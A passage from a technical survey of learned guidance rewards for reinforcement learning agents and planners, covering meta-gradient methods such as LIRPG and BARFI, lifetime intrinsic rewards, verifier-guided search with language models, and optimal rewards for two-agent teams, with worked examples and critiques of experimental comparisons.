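All these rewards relied on hand-chosen features or on tables too large for most problems. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) instead trained a neural network to compute a bonus for each action from the last four screens of an Atari game. The planner was UCT, which used the game emulator as its model and the change in score plus this bonus as its guidance reward.

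PGRD's gradient estimates were so noisy that the network's weights could diverge. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the running average of the objective reward from each new reward before the update. They trained for up to 5,000 games or a million steps, then fixed the bonus and tested it in 20 games.

The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of 25 games, by a factor of more than ten in four of them. But computing it raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. To see whether more planning would use this time better, the researchers also tested plain UCT with either twice the depth or twice as many trajectories. Both took slightly longer per decision than the agent with the bonus. These are the average scores in five of the games:

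| Game | Plain UCT | Learned bonus | Twice the depth | Twice the trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |

In 15 of the 18 games, the bonus also beat the better of the two larger searches. In the other ten of the 25 games, a larger search had the higher average score, though often only slightly. In the median game, the score was 26 per cent higher with the bonus than with the better larger search.

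The bonus often reflected bad outcomes many steps ahead. In Q\*Bert, a character who jumps off a pyramid falls for many steps before losing a life, so a search of limited depth may stop before reaching that loss. The network learned to penalise moves that would lead off the edge.

This only partly mitigates the problem, because the time limit covers using the bonus but not training it. If each training step was one decision, a million steps at 300 milliseconds each would take about 83 hours for a single game. That may be worthwhile for a designer who will run the planner for a long time. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare the bonus with a leaf value trained on the same number of games, so their result doesn't show that the network should learn a reward rather than an evaluation.

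### Learned guides and more search since 2025

Board-game programs now usually learn their evaluations. AlphaZero and its successors use a neural network to choose which moves to search and to evaluate the resulting positions. *Rapfi* (2025) describes a Gomoku program of the same name that must divide a fixed budget, as the nested agent does, because a more accurate evaluation leaves less time for search.

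More search still helps when the evaluation is learned. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program with a fixed network scored 0.318 against an opponent when it searched 200 positions per move and 0.748 when it searched 1,600. Over most of this range, each doubling of the search added about 81 Elo points, enough to score 61 per cent against an otherwise equal player. Because the network was fixed, the experiment doesn't show how to divide computation between training and search. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a program learns how long to plan before each action.

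The same trade-off arises when language models solve problems. A model can write many solutions and take the most common answer, or it can write fewer and use a learned *verifier* to pick the best. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computing cost, using a verifier that writes out its own reasoning. If a verification is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions with V verifications each cost

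$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

With λ = 2 and V = 32, each verified solution takes as much computation as 65 unverified ones. On mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model, the verifier needed up to 8 times the computation to match majority voting. It eventually did 3.8 per cent better than voting at its best, but needed 128 times the computation.

Here learning a guide helps at large computational budgets, whereas in Bratman and colleagues' experiments it helped at small ones. This is probably because a planner with a correct model approaches optimal behaviour as it searches more, leaving the learned reward nothing to correct. Majority voting, by contrast, levels off at about 128 solutions, and further samples can't help if the model's most common answer is wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for learned guidance in answering factual questions by searching documents.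 A search guided by a learned value model reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, above the level at which independent attempts stopped improving.

These guides predict whether an answer will be correct. Their training, unlike that of a guidance reward, doesn't account for how a particular search will use them, and a search can exploit their errors. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested tree searches guided by a model that scores each step of a solution. The searches took more computation than generating complete solutions and choosing the one with the best score, but did no better. The scores also became less reliable later in a solution. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which using an imperfect reward model to choose from more candidates made the results worse.

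Adapting the guide to the search can improve the results. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a language model solved 53.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems with a beam search that didn't use a reward model. Choosing the best of 64 complete solutions solved 65.8 per cent, and using a reward model's scores to guide each step solved 66.4 per cent. Adding a penalty to the step scores raised this to 70.2 per cent, with the same language model and reward model. At a smaller search size, the penalty increased the running time by 0.27 per cent.

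## Gradient ascent through a learning agent

PGRD needs an agent that plans, because it differentiates the calculation that turns a reward into an action. Many agents have no model to plan with and instead store a policy in the weights of a neural network, which they adjust with experience. A new guidance reward affects such an agent's behavior only through later updates to the policy. To improve the reward by gradient ascent, the designer therefore has to differentiate through the agent's learning. The resulting gradient is called a *meta-gradient*.

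### Differentiating one update

Let θ be the parameters of the policy, η the parameters of the guidance reward and α the agent's learning rate. The agent takes one step up the gradient of its expected guidance return:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J_{\text{guidance}}(\theta; \eta)$$

The designer scores the new policy by the objective. Since η affects this score only through θ′, the chain rule gives

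$$\frac{dJ_{\text{objective}}(\theta')}{d\eta} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{objective}}(\theta') \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}, \qquad \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta} \nabla_\theta J_{\text{guidance}}(\theta; \eta)$$

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the objective, evaluated at the updated policy. The second measures how much a small change in the reward would have moved each policy parameter. The calculation treats the old θ as a constant, even though it depends on earlier versions of the reward.

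Suppose an agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. It picks arm A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}) and otherwise picks B. The objective reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the guidance reward is η for A and 0 for B. At the start η = 0, α = 1 and θ = 0, so the agent picks A half the time.

The expected guidance reward is ησ(θ). The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, so the update gives θ′ = 0.25η and dθ′/dη = 0.25. The expected objective reward after the update is σ(θ′), which also has a slope of 0.25 at θ′ = 0, so the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

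With η = 0 the agent would learn nothing. If the designer raises η to 1, the update gives θ′ = 0.25, and the chance of choosing A rises from 0.50 to about 0.56.

The meta-gradient here is positive at every value of η, so the outer loop would keep raising the reward forever. A larger η has the same effect as a larger learning rate. Designers therefore usually limit a learned reward. The meta-gradient also shrinks quickly when the policy is nearly certain, so the outer loop changes the reward very slowly if the agent has settled on the wrong arm. For example, if the agent picks A only 1 per cent of the time and η is 0, both slopes are 0.0099 and their product is about 0.0001.

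### A learned bonus for games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, turned this calculation into an algorithm called LIRPG. A neural network computes a bonus r_η from the agent's observation and action. The agent learns from the objective reward plus the bonus multiplied by a fixed weight λ.

```
start with random policy weights θ and bonus weights η
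repeat:
  1. act with policy θ; record states, actions and objective rewards
  2. θ' ← θ + α × (policy gradient for objective reward + λ × bonus)
  3. estimate g, the gradient of the objective at θ', from the record
  4. estimate D = dθ'/dη
  5. η ← η + β × (g · D)
  6. θ ← θ'
```

Line 3 should use experience from the new policy, but that would require a second episode for every update. LIRPG instead reuses the old record and corrects for the difference by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy is more likely to take than the old one was.

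For an action a_t in state s_t, line 4 works out as

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha \lambda\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)$$

A bonus at step i reinforces the actions before it, with a discounted effect on earlier ones. If those actions also improve the objective, line 5 raises the bonus. The network can thus learn to reward the agent as soon as something useful happens, even when the objective reward comes much later.

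Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, using A2C, a standard policy gradient method. They picked games in which A2C did well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. Each agent had five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with the learned bonus scored higher in all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine of them, on a scale normalised to human scores.

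In many of these games, an agent that survives longer scores more, so the researchers also tried A2C with a constant bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stayed alive. LIRPG beat this too, except in Space Invaders and Asterix.

However, the tuning favoured LIRPG. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of another setting, and reported the best result. They left A2C at its default settings and chose the survival bonus from tests on only two games. The best of up to 24 noisy results tends to look good even if the learned bonus does nothing, so the smaller gains are hard to interpret.

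Their second experiment is a better test. Five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, had to learn to move in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The researchers gave the objective reward in a lump every 10, 20 or 40 steps, so that the agent couldn't easily tell which movements had produced it. They trained the agent with PPO, in ten runs of a million steps, and didn't tune LIRPG for each body. With a delay of 20 steps, the learned bonus significantly improved the results for four bodies and made them worse for the fifth, a four-legged "ant". The learned bonus was also compared with a survival bonus that was tuned for each body. It did better on four of the five bodies and about as well on the other.

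In a variant of this test, the policy learned from the bonus alone and the objective reward trained only the bonus network. The results were similar for three bodies, worse for the hopper and better for a running "half-cheetah". A survival bonus on its own would give these agents no reason to move forward, so the network had learned something about the task. But Zheng and colleagues had multiplied the objective reward by 0.01 in the combined version, which may partly explain why removing it made so little difference.

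LIRPG learns its bonus within the same lifetime as the policy, so both comparisons give the agents equal experience, but not equal computation. LIRPG trains an extra reward network and an extra value function, and differentiates through each policy update. The experiments don't test how A2C or PPO would perform with a larger network or more updates.

### What a short look-ahead favours

For a small learning rate, the score after one update is approximately

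$$J_{\text{objective}}(\theta') \approx J_{\text{objective}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \nabla J_{\text{objective}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla J_{\text{guidance}}(\theta; \eta)$$

For guidance gradients of a given length, the last term is largest when the two gradients point the same way. So the best reward for one small update moves the policy in the same direction as the objective reward would on average. Its advantage over the objective reward must come from something other than the average direction, such as longer steps or less noise. Less noise would explain why a bonus at every step helps when the objective reward comes at only a few steps.

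Devidze simplifies the meta-gradient by evaluating the objective's gradient at the old policy. The approximation error is small if the gradient changes little over one policy update.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, leave out the look-ahead altogether and train the reward to bring the two gradients into line. They call each gradient a "motivation". Their guidance reward is a weighted sum of events that the designer lists, such as eating or picking up a weapon, and they choose the weights to maximise

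$$z_{\text{objective}} \cdot z_{\text{guidance}} - \beta\, \lVert z_{\text{guidance}} \rVert$$

where each z is a policy gradient. The penalty stands in for dividing by the length of the guidance gradient, since only its direction should count. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that this solves the designer's problem, but it considers a single policy update and takes the objective's gradient before the update as a substitute for the gradient after it. The method is therefore a cheaper approximation to the one-step meta-gradient.

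In three small grid worlds and two MuJoCo tasks, this method outperformed plain PPO, LIRPG, potential-based shaping and a bonus for rare events. In one grid world, eating apples or poison affected the objective reward ten steps later, and the method learned a positive weight for apples and a negative one for poison. The MuJoCo results are less convincing. The agents received their objective reward only at the end of each attempt, but the events were defined as ranges of the hidden step-by-step reward (11 ranges for the hopper), so the guidance reward could recover much of the information that the delay was meant to remove.

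Wang and colleagues want the guidance reward to have the same optimal policy as the objective, so their method wouldn't suit an agent that can't reach that policy, like the one in the Dark Room.

Another difficulty is that the best reward changes as the policy improves. In *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2020), Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues trained an agent that practises between scored matches. It receives the objective reward only in matches, and learns from a guidance reward during practice. In their simplest world, the agent carries trash along a corridor of eight squares from the left end to a bin at the right, then goes back for more. They froze the policy at the first match and again after 200 matches, and let the guidance reward converge each time. At the first match, the reward was highest towards the right. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably deliver one load, and the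 reward was highest at the left end for an agent without trash. To reach that state, the agent had to empty the trash and then walk back, and it still had to learn to walk back.

Rajendran and colleagues also tested agents that practised Pong against a wall and PacMan without ghosts. These agents did better than agents that learned only from matches, though practice also gave them more experience.

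### Rewards for a whole lifetime

A one-step method can't measure the benefit of a reward that makes the agent worse now but better later. To find such rewards, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) scores the agent over its whole lifetime, as in the original definition of the problem. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and lasts for many episodes. The agent learns from the guidance reward alone, and only that reward carries over to the next lifetime.

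A recurrent neural network produces the reward. It keeps a running summary of the agent's lifetime so far, including the objective rewards, so it can reward the agent for its first visit to a square but not its tenth.

An exact meta-gradient would have to go back through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues stop after five and use a *lifetime value function* V to estimate the objective reward still to come:

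$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n})$$

Here r is the objective reward and τ is the history of the lifetime. V is learned from experience like an ordinary value function, but its predictions continue past the end of the current episode. If a bad episode reveals something useful, V can go up.

Their Random ABC world shows why this matters. A room of 25 squares contains objects A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after ten steps. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, A's value is drawn between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent with a single episode should go to C, but an agent with 50 should try both and keep going to the better one, which is worth about 0.40 on average. Ignoring discounting, the agent with 50 episodes would earn about 19 over its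 lifetime, compared with 12.5 if it always chose C.

The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It also captured what the agent needed to know in three other worlds:

| World | Task | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal that stays in one place for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then returning to it |
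| Random ABC | Choose among objects of unknown value | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one; always avoiding B |
| Key-Box | Collect a key, then open one of three boxes of unknown value | Picking up the key, which has no value in itself |
| Non-stationary ABC | Choose between A and C, which swap values of 1 and −1 every 250 episodes | Less commitment to the better object shortly before each swap |

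In Empty Rooms, a standard bonus for rarely visited places also made the agent explore, but the bonus kept distracting the agent after the agent had found the goal. In Key-Box, agents with the objective reward never learned to open a box. In the last world, the reward for the agent's current favourite became negative a few episodes before the swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster when the values changed.

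Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Scoring by episode instead of by lifetime made the results worse in every world except Empty Rooms. A reward network that saw only the current step did badly in every world, so the network's memory was essential. The agent's own policy had no such memory, so some of the benefit may come from information that the reward supplies and the agent lacks, as with the bird's inverse-recency feature.

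Training the reward also required a lot of experience, with 200,000 updates that each used 64 lifetimes running in parallel. With the settings for Random ABC, this comes to about 256 million steps, or at least half a million complete lifetimes. The agents with the objective reward or a curiosity bonus had no such preparation.

### New actions and new learning rules

RL² and MAML are a more even comparison, because they also train in advance on many tasks. RL² learns a recurrent policy whose memory lasts the whole lifetime. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt quickly. Both transfer a way of behaving, whereas the learned reward has to train a randomly initialized policy.

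When the agent stayed the same, RL² did better than the learned reward. RL² and MAML could already find their way around the room in the first episode. Agents with the learned reward eventually overtook MAML and came close to RL².

The order changed when Zheng and colleagues swapped the agent's left and right actions, and its up and down actions, in Random ABC. The policies from RL² and MAML did poorly because they were still strongly biased towards the actions' old meanings. The learned reward could still train a new agent, as it could when they added four diagonal moves. They explain that the reward depends on the changes the agent brings about, whichever action causes them.

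A reward trained with one kind of policy gradient agent also helped a Q-learner. This is consistent with Sorg's finding that the optimal reward depends on the agent, because Zheng and colleagues didn't train a reward specifically for Q-learners and so didn't measure how much better it would have been. The new agents also faced the same objects in the same room as the original agent.

### Looking further ahead

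A longer look-ahead gives a better meta-gradient, but ordinary differentiation has to store every intermediate policy, so its memory use grows with the number of updates. The slot machine shows what a short look-ahead misses. Suppose the agent also pays a penalty of 0.05θ², which stops it from becoming completely certain. Starting from θ = 0 and with η close to 0, each update is then approximately

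$$\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.25\,\eta$$

| Updates before scoring | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.256 |
| 20 | 0.549 |
| No limit | 0.625 |

The one-step method captures a tenth of the full effect. Its sign is correct here, but in Random ABC a short look-ahead could produce the wrong sign, penalising the agent for trying A.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, go directly to the bottom row. If the agent has converged to θ\*, its policy update Δ(θ\*, η) is zero. This must stay true after a small change in η, so θ\* has to move by just enough to cancel the effect of that change on the update:

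$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -H^{-1} A, \qquad H = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}, \quad A = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \eta}$$

In the slot-machine example, H = −0.1 and A = 0.25, so dθ\*/dη = 2.5. Multiplying this by the objective's slope of 0.25 gives 0.625. This *implicit gradient* depends only on the final policy, not on how the agent reached it.

For a neural network with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries. BARFI avoids storing or inverting H by using a *Neumann series*, which for the slot machine is 1/0.1 = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + .... Five terms give a meta-gradient of 0.256, the same as looking five updates ahead. Each term needs only the product of H with a vector, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters and doesn't depend on how many updates the agent has made.

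The formula is valid only if the agent converges and H has an inverse. It also measures only the final policy's performance. The policy that a Fish-or-Bait agent would eventually reach matters little if the agent dies after 12,000 steps. To favour faster learning, Gupta and colleagues let BARFI choose the agent's discount factor too, and penalise values close to 1. A reward that works with a low discount factor has to indicate soon after an action whether that action was good.

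In their experiments, a designer supplies a hint in the form of an extra reward, and BARFI learns how much weight to give it in each state. They tested good and bad hints in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and in mountain car. Higher scores are better, up to 500 in CartPole and 1 in mountain car:

| How the agent uses the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | Mountain car, good hint | Mountain car, partly useful hint |
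|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adds it to the objective reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Uses it as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simply adding the hint works if the hint is good. BARFI does almost as well with a good hint and still does well with a bad one. The odd results for shaping arise because the hints depend on the agent's action, and the form of shaping that Ng and colleagues proved safe doesn't allow this. With a discount factor below 1, an agent that follows a good hint at every step loses slightly more potential than it gains, so it receives a small penalty each time.

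The table has no agent that learns from the objective reward alone, so the results show that BARFI can protect a learner from bad hints, but not that its reward is better than the objective reward.

### Learning the reward without differentiating the learner

The outer loop can also treat the agent's learning as a black box, as evolutionary search does. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) uses a reinforcement learning agent as the reward function. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the learner, and PPO trains it to increase the learner's objective return over a lifetime. It is similar to the critic in Bratman and colleagues' nested agent, but that critic chooses whole reward functions instead of individual rewards.

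The black-box method works with any learning rule, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of updates the learner makes. But it is noisier than a meta-gradient, because it has to discover by trial and error how a reward affects the policy, while a meta-gradient uses the known effect.

Pappalardo and colleagues trained one reward function for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. The learner was allowed only 4,000 steps. On 50 new versions of each task, with different positions, the learned reward led to a higher success rate than a detailed hand-written reward. In these tests, the learned reward function received information only about whether the learner had succeeded, but it had been trained with the hand-written reward as the objective.

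Pappalardo and colleagues then trained a single reward function on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others. On the new tasks, the reward still improved a random policy, but the success rate was much lower than on the training tasks. They also trained a network to evaluate each action directly, instead of using a reward and the return calculated from it. This did slightly better, so a reward may not be the best thing to learn. Each update of the reward used 30 lifetimes, or 120,000 steps of learner experience. They acknowledge that this phase is resource-intensive and leave the comparison with meta-gradients to later work.

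*InterReal* (2026) applies a similar outer loop to a humanoid robot that learns to handle objects. A small network adjusts the robot's reward during training and is rewarded when the errors in the robot's movements shrink. The paper describes the added computation as minimal because the network learns alongside a single policy and updates only occasionally. But the network's own reward depends on how much the errors change within a limited time window, so it may undervalue a reward that helps the robot only later.

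### Two-level training for language models

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies PGRD, LIRPG and BARFI as *bi-level* methods, in which an outer problem depends on the solution to an inner one. Work on language models now uses the same formulation, though each inner solution takes far more computation.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for learning a reward from examples of good reasoning. Solving the two-level problem directly takes too much computation for a language model, so the method alternates between the levels, improving the reward for a few steps and then training the model on the current reward. Unlike LIRPG, it doesn't calculate how a change in the reward would alter the model's next update. The reward can score every token (a word or part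 of a word) or only some of them, in which case each unscored token takes the score of the next scored one.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) keeps the designer's objective in the outer loop. A language model with weights ψ writes reward programs φ, and v(φ) is the performance on validation data after training with program φ. The outer gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \pi_\psi}\left[\, v(\phi)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi) \,\right]$$

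This is the policy gradient formula from PGRD, with a whole program in place of an action. The method compares each program with the average of its group and makes the better ones more likely. GPT-4 in Eureka also receives scores for its programs, but its weights never change. The formula can handle ordinary code and long training runs because it doesn't differentiate through the inner training. A meta-gradient does, so it needs a reward with continuous parameters and a short, differentiable update. However, every program in the group needs a training run before each outer-loop update.

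Another approach is to choose an inner problem with a known solution. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's return. The best policy is then a softmax over the values of the actions, and the paper proves that this still holds for a neural network that can represent that policy. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose network is too small to represent it, and this is one of the limits that can make it useful to give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's objective.

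It isn't yet clear whether any of these gains would remain if the methods were compared using equal computation. Among the methods for smaller agents, LIRPG comes closest to such a test because it learns its bonus during the same steps as the policy, but it uses more computation per step. The 2020 lifetime rewards and the black-box rewards need a long training phase that their comparisons with the objective reward leave out. That phase may be worthwhile if many later agents can use the result, but a language model's developer usually trains one large model at a time, so fewer later runs would benefit. A fair test would allow the same total computation for training longer with the objective reward or for trying several handwritten rewards.

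## Separate learned rewards in a two-agent team

In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) gave two planning agents a joint task and a limited time for each decision. They tested whether the agents should spend part of that time learning their own rewards, comparing the options at equal computing time. Each agent in a team has to act without knowing what its teammate is about to do, a limitation that a lone agent doesn't have.

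In a cooperative team, every agent normally receives the same reward at each step, called the *shared team reward*. This is the designer's objective reward, and it depends on what the whole team does. Liu and colleagues still used it to score the team, but let each agent pursue its own guidance reward.

### One guidance reward for each agent

For a team of n agents, the designer has to choose n guidance rewards together:

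$$(r_1^*, \dots, r_n^*) = \arg\max_{r_1 \in \mathcal{R}_1, \dots, r_n \in \mathcal{R}_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A_1(r_1), \dots, A_n(r_n), E \rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

A_i(r_i) is agent i using guidance reward r_i, and h is the joint history of the agents' observations and actions in environment E. F(h) is the average objective reward per step. If every reward space includes the objective reward, the best set of guidance rewards scores at least as high as the shared team reward, for the same reason as with a single agent.

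A small example shows why the designer can't choose the rewards one at a time. Suppose there are two jobs, gathering food and guarding a shelter. Each agent picks a job without communicating, and the team earns 1 if they pick different jobs and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 picks food with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the expected score is

$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If both agents get the shared team reward and each thinks its teammate is equally likely to pick either job, each expects the same reward from both jobs. They may therefore pick at random and score 0.5 on average. A food bonus that changes both agents' behaviour in the same way doesn't help, because with p = q the average score is 2p(1 − p), which is never above 0.5. If agent 1 gets a bonus for food and agent 2 gets one for guarding, they can score 1.

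The right bonus for one agent also depends on what the other is learning. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is zero when q = 0.5. If agent 2 drifts to q = 0.6, the slope becomes −0.2 and agent 1 should move towards guarding, which gives agent 2 more reason to gather food. If agent 2 drifts to q = 0.4 instead, the slope becomes 0.2 and agent 1 should move towards gathering. The two divisions of labour are equally good, but the agents have to arrive at the same one.

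As with a single agent, the solution depends on the agents' limitations. Liu and colleagues contrast this dependence with older ways of designing rewards for groups. Researchers in *collective intelligence* also look for individual rewards that serve a common goal, but they ignore these limitations. *Mechanism design*, the study in economics of rules for auctions and similar procedures, typically assumes a central auctioneer and agents that can tell the auctioneer what they want.

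Individual rewards can also make a team perform worse. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, warn that misaligned incentives can cause poor coordination, particularly when the task itself rarely gives a reward. They still consider it challenging to design extra rewards for teams, and use a language model to guide the design.

### A planner, a reward learner and a model of the teammate

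Each agent in the 2014 study has an actor and a critic, as in Bratman and colleagues' nested agent. The actor is a UCT planner, and the critic uses PGRD to adjust the actor's guidance reward. Each agent also has a model of its teammate.

The planner needs this model even though it knows exactly how the world responds to any pair of actions, because every simulated step also requires an action from the teammate. The agents can't communicate, so each one counts its teammate's past actions and samples from these frequencies. If the teammate has gone left on 40 of its 50 visits to a square, it will go left from there in about 80 per cent of the simulations. Before an agent has any observations, it treats all its teammate's actions as equally likely.

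The guidance reward is the objective reward plus a single weighted feature:

$$R_i(h) = R_O(h) + \theta_i \left(1 - \frac{1}{c_i(h)}\right)$$

Here c_i(h) is the number of steps since agent i was last at its present location, which makes this the inverse-recency feature for places. An agent that stays put has c = 1 and gets no bonus. A positive weight encourages exploration. With θ = 0.05, for example, moving to a square the agent last visited ten steps ago adds 0.045 to its reward. A negative weight discourages exploration, so with θ = −0.05 the same move subtracts 0.045. Both weights start at 0, so the agents begin with the shared team reward. The feature depends only on an agent's own movements, so the agents can compute it without exchanging information.

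To apply PGRD to a UCT planner, the critic uses an estimate of the gradient of Q that Sorg and colleagues had worked out in 2011. With only one adjustable weight, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial Q(a)}{\partial \theta} \approx \text{average over simulations that begin with } a \text{ of } \sum_k \gamma^k \phi_k$$

where φ_k is the value of the inverse-recency feature at step k of the simulation. If the agent chooses an action that leads to more novelty than the alternatives and objective reward follows, θ goes up. If a penalty follows, θ goes down.

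The estimate ignores that a different reward would also change which trajectories UCT simulates. Sorg and colleagues justify this omission by noting that the effect becomes negligible as the number of simulations grows, but these agents run at most 500.

Both critics receive the same objective reward, whichever agent caused it. A penalty for a broken shelter therefore also changes the weight of an agent that was right to be far away gathering food.

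Because both agents learn at the same time, each also faces a *nonstationary* problem, one in which the results of the same action change over time. When agent 1's weight changes, so does its behaviour, and agent 2's record of past behaviour predicts future behaviour less well. Agent 2 then plans differently and adjusts its own weight in response to different rewards, which changes the situation for agent 1. Liu and colleagues warn that this could keep the rewards from settling or add more poor combinations in which they get stuck. *LIGS* (2021), a paper on learning extra rewards for teams, raises a similar concern about adding another learning process to a system that already has several.

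### Food-Shelter and Pursuit

In Food-Shelter, one of the two test worlds, the agents have two distinct jobs. The world has seven rows and five columns, with a shelter in the middle of the bottom row, where both agents start. Walls divide the upper part into five corridors, and food lies at the top of one of them. When an agent gathers the food, more appears at the top of a different corridor.

The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step and stays broken until an agent goes there and repairs it, which takes one action. Food is worth 1. Liu, Singh and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward for each step with a broken shelter in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, an earlier conference version of the study. Since an intact shelter breaks after 3.3 steps on average, one agent should stay there while the other gathers food. The score is the average objective reward over 5,000 steps.

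Both agents can see where the food is, but the top of an outermost corridor is eight moves from the shelter, and gathering the food takes a ninth action. Like the bird that could see a distant worm, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't plan all the way from the shelter to food there. A bonus for visiting new places can bring the agent close enough to plan the rest of the way.

In Pursuit, the two agents chase a prey around a grid of 25 squares for 10,000 steps. They earn a reward of 1 each time they pin it in a corner, which neither can do alone. The prey sees the agents' moves before making its own, and tries to stay as far from them as possible. After each capture, the agents return to their starting corner and the prey to the opposite one. The task requires coordination, but the agents have no obvious separate roles.

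Later theory helps to explain why the two worlds might favour different rewards. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) consider agents that each divide one unit of effort among M tasks. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is its lowest task score. A team of at least M agents can then earn 1 by assigning a specialist to every task, but only 1/M if all its members have to divide their effort in the same way. If a task's score is instead the smallest effort any agent puts into it, specialisation brings no gain. Food-Shelter resembles the first case, because one agent is enough for each job. Pursuit is closer to the second, because both agents have to contribute to a capture. However, the theory covers only the best possible behaviour under a team reward, not which guidance rewards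 would lead limited agents to it.

Liu and colleagues compared three teams in each world:

- The *objective-reward* team plans with the shared team reward and doesn't learn a reward.
- In the *separate-reward* team, each agent learns its own θ.
- In the *common-reward* team, both agents use the average of their two gradients for every update, so they always have the same θ.

Averaging the gradients requires the agents to share information while they learn, which the separate-reward team doesn't need to do.

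### Scores at equal computing time

The conference version reports that each team planned to depths of 2 to 8 steps with 50 to 500 trajectories, 70 combinations in all. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials and measured the time per decision, including reward learning, so they could test for strong mitigation at any time limit. They used the same PGRD settings throughout without tuning them, so the result doesn't depend on a search for favourable learning rates.

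Both teams that learned rewards beat the objective-reward team at every time limit in both worlds, including limits of more than a second per decision. In Food-Shelter, the separate-reward team did best and the objective-reward team was far behind. In Pursuit, the common-reward team did best and the separate-reward team came second. According to Liu and colleagues, these results were the first evidence of strong mitigation in a team. Planning depth mattered much more than the number of trajectories, which fits the idea that the bonus mainly makes up for planning too few steps ahead.

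Most of the improvement in Food-Shelter came from learning any reward at all. The separate-reward team's lead over the common-reward team was slight at some time limits and larger at others. In the job-picking example, agents with a common reward could do no better than chance. In Food-Shelter, a common reward can still lead the agents to act differently, because they can be in different places and each plans around its own model of the other. Amir and colleagues found something similar in simulations where all the agents had identical policy networks. The advantage of a specialised team disappeared when the agents' observations were rich enough, because the same network could then produce different behaviour in each agent.

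In Pursuit, the separate-reward team must have done worse than the common-reward team because good weights were harder to find. It could have learned two equal weights, so its best pair of rewards can't be worse than the best common reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the common-reward team has an easier learning task because it learns one weight instead of two. Averaging the gradients probably helps too, since it halves the variance of the errors in the two estimates if those errors are independent and equally large.

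The experiments support learning a reward over using the same time for more search, but they don't compare it with simpler ways to improve the team. A designer who understood Food-Shelter could assign the two jobs by hand. A fixed exploration bonus for one agent might also work, as might an estimate of future value at the end of each simulation.

### How the agents divide the work

To measure specialisation in Food-Shelter, Liu and colleagues calculated for each agent

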